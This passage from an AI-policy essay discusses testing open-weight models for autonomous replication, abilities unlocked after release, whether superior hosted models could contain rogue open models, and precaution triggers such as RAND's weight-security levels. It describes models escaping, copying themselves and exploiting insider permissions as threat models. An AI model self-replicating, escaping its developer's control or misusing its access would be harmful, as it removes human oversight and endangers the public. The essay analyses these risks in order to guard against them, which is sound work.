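People can hand control to a model, which is a good reason to keep testing for ARA. A model that can support itself needs a person only to start it, whereas one that can't needs someone to keep paying its bills and fixing its mistakes, and the police can find that person. The ability to self-support therefore determines how much a careless or malicious person can set in motion. For the same reason, it makes little sense to exclude replication that a human has permitted, as the Seoul statement did. When anyone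 can download the weights, testers should assume that someone will give permission, and should supply the accounts and starting money themselves.

### Abilities that people bring out after release

A replication test measures what a model can do with the fine-tuning and software the testers have at the time. People may later build much more capable agents from the same weights. Kinniment and colleagues therefore recommended judging a model by the most powerful agents that people might build from it, including with methods not yet developed.

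Reasoning models show how this can happen. In July 2024 Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and had no special training in working through a problem at length before answering. In February 2025 researchers released s1, a set of 1,000 questions with worked-out reasoning that people could use to teach an ordinary model that skill cheaply. Anyone who had saved Llama could then try it, which testers could not have done on the day Llama was released.

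The change can also be in the software around a model rather than in its weights. The software behind the AI-driven worm let an unaltered 2025 model exploit flaws disclosed in 2026. Suppose similar software raises a model's success rate at copying itself from 10% to 30%. If each copy makes four attempts, the average number of new copies it produces rises from 0.4 to 1.2, so a population that would have died out can now grow.

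In the earlier table, a published model can therefore move from the left-hand column to the right, but not back up to the row where its developer controls it. When better testing methods appear, a developer can retest a hosted model and tighten its safeguards if the results are worse, but can do little more than warn people if the model's weights are open.

Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. They can fine-tune a model for the dangerous skill before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and set the limit well below the point where harm becomes likely. They can also consider the model's general ability and training compute, on the theory that a generally capable model probably has skills nobody has brought out yet. But training compute, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to any particular danger, and nobody knows how large the margin should be because it depends on methods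 that don't exist yet.

Newer models sometimes make the problem less serious. By the time people could turn Llama into a reasoning model, DeepSeek had published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that was much cheaper to run, so an improved Llama added little. If open-weight models keep advancing, old ones will usually be a poor choice for an attacker. The objection is strongest if developers stop publishing their best models because of the danger. People would then work on the most capable model already available, possibly for years.

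### Could stronger hosted models contain the damage?

Andrew Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that people who write about losing control of AI focus too much on a few leading companies. Even if Anthropic learned to keep Claude fully under control, its methods would not control powerful open models, which many other people will run with few precautions or none. He criticizes Amodei, among others, whose long essay on AI risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, did not mention open models. Most of the defences Amodei proposed depend on dangerous people not having the weights.

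Dickson opposes regulating open models today. He regards them as an important public good and a check on the power of large companies, but he complains that nobody has a plan for their risks.

When Dickson asked researchers why they left open models out of their forecasts, they most often answered that hosted models would be so far ahead that their owners could neutralise any threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, said something similar in an exchange Dickson quotes. Kokotajlo thought a minor company might publish an open-weight model in 2028 as capable as the best model of February 2027. By then, he wrote, "an army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group building a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they didn't. He added that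 he was not confident.

Dickson has three main replies. First, finding such a group would mean watching people who use open models all over the world. *AI 2027* does not describe this drastic policy, few AI leaders would defend it in public, and Amodei himself warns against mass surveillance with AI. Second, no country could impose such a system on the others without their agreement, whatever its technology. Third, the protection may come too late, because models are already starting to help with biological weapons while the protective superintelligences don't exist.

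He also doubts that hosted models are far enough ahead, and puts their lead in recent years at 6 to 12 months. Later evidence supports him, at least in cybersecurity. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level in hacking and had weak safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a cheaper rival as dangerous, but Lambert, who is much more sympathetic to open models, also judged the two models about equally capable.

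A five-month gap does not refute Kokotajlo, however. His argument depends on how much more capable the hosted models are, and if AI progress became much faster, five months could make an enormous difference in capability. The containment argument is therefore strongest if progress speeds up that much, which may not happen, and weaker until then.

Whether containment works also depends on what the open model is doing. A self-replicating copy has to connect to other people's machines, and a defender with a better model could detect those connections. If someone runs a copy offline at home, defenders have nothing to detect until that person acts on what they have learned. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works better against autonomous replication than against human-run copies, which also worry Dickson.

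In a reply to Amodei, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, instead calls open weights the mildest of the serious AI risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading company, while it is testing a new model or when someone with access makes a mistake. Microsoft and other companies also write in their open letter that outsiders may be unable to detect failures in closed models.

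This is a good argument for watching leading companies closely, because the most capable models appear there first, but a weaker one for worrying less about open models. A company can usually shut down its own servers after an accident. If open models follow within months, people who can't be relied on to shut anything down will soon have the ability that caused the accident.

### Three possible triggers for precautions

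To act in time, a government or company needs a trigger. It could use the result of a capability test, the decision to publish a model, or the standard of security that a model's weights require, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A capability test | Dangerous skills, possibly before anyone outside has the weights | Skills that people bring out later, and harm that needs no such skill |
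| The decision to publish | Every deliberate release, including of models that passed their tests | Theft, leaks and escapes, and releases by developers who ignore the rule |
| A standard of security against theft | Weaknesses that a thief or an escaping model could exploit | Deliberate releases, and copying by people the developer trusts with the files |

Of the three triggers, only a capability test measures the model itself. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would be a trigger of this kind, but which models they caught would depend on the skills tested. A replication test would have correctly cleared LLaMA, but it would also clear an image model that offenders use to produce child sexual abuse material. Tests for biological and cyber skills would catch some models that can't replicate. A replication test is useful alongside these because any other dangerous skill is harder to contain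 in a model that can support itself.

The decision to publish is easy to identify, and it is the developer's last chance to act. A rule triggered by publication doesn't require anyone to predict which skill will prove dangerous. But if the rule doesn't depend on what a model can do, it applies equally to a powerful model and a harmless one that runs on a phone, which would burden a lot of useful work. A sensible rule would require more evidence for more capable models, so it would still need capability tests.

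A rule about publication also has to cover more than public downloads. Meta had not published LLaMA when it sent the weights to approved researchers, but sending them made the leak possible. A rule could apply whenever weights leave the developer's control, including when the developer gives them to a customer, as Mistral did before Miqu leaked.

The usual standard for protecting weights against theft is the five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. It defines each level by the strongest attacker the developer should be able to keep out.

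| Level | Strongest attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | $1 billion |

Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are around level three, and neither company immediately responded, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Daily Sabah describes the report as placing the companies "at or just below" level three, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes it as placing them below that level. The difference matters because a company below level three may not be able to stop organised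 criminals or a dishonest employee.

A security standard also covers part of the danger from autonomous replication. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats theft and a model's own escape as two ways for the same dangerous system to spread. It recommends security that can stop both AI systems and well-resourced human attackers, and warns that a system may keep improving after it gets out. Xudong Pan, who led the Fudan replication experiments, co-wrote the paper.

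Protection against people does not automatically work against a model. RAND's scale describes attackers trying to get in, but an AI agent that helps run the company's computers starts inside, and may have passwords and permissions that an outside thief would need months to obtain. A developer therefore has to limit what its own models can reach, and test those limits against its most capable model. The required security level should also rise with the model's abilities, and the developer has to reach it before training finishes, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

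High security has limited value if the same weights will soon be public. If a company protects a model at security level five for six months and then publishes it, the security has delayed public access by only six months. The benefit is also short-lived if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model, because a thief would then have no reason to break in. From then on, the company's security would protect its business more than the public.
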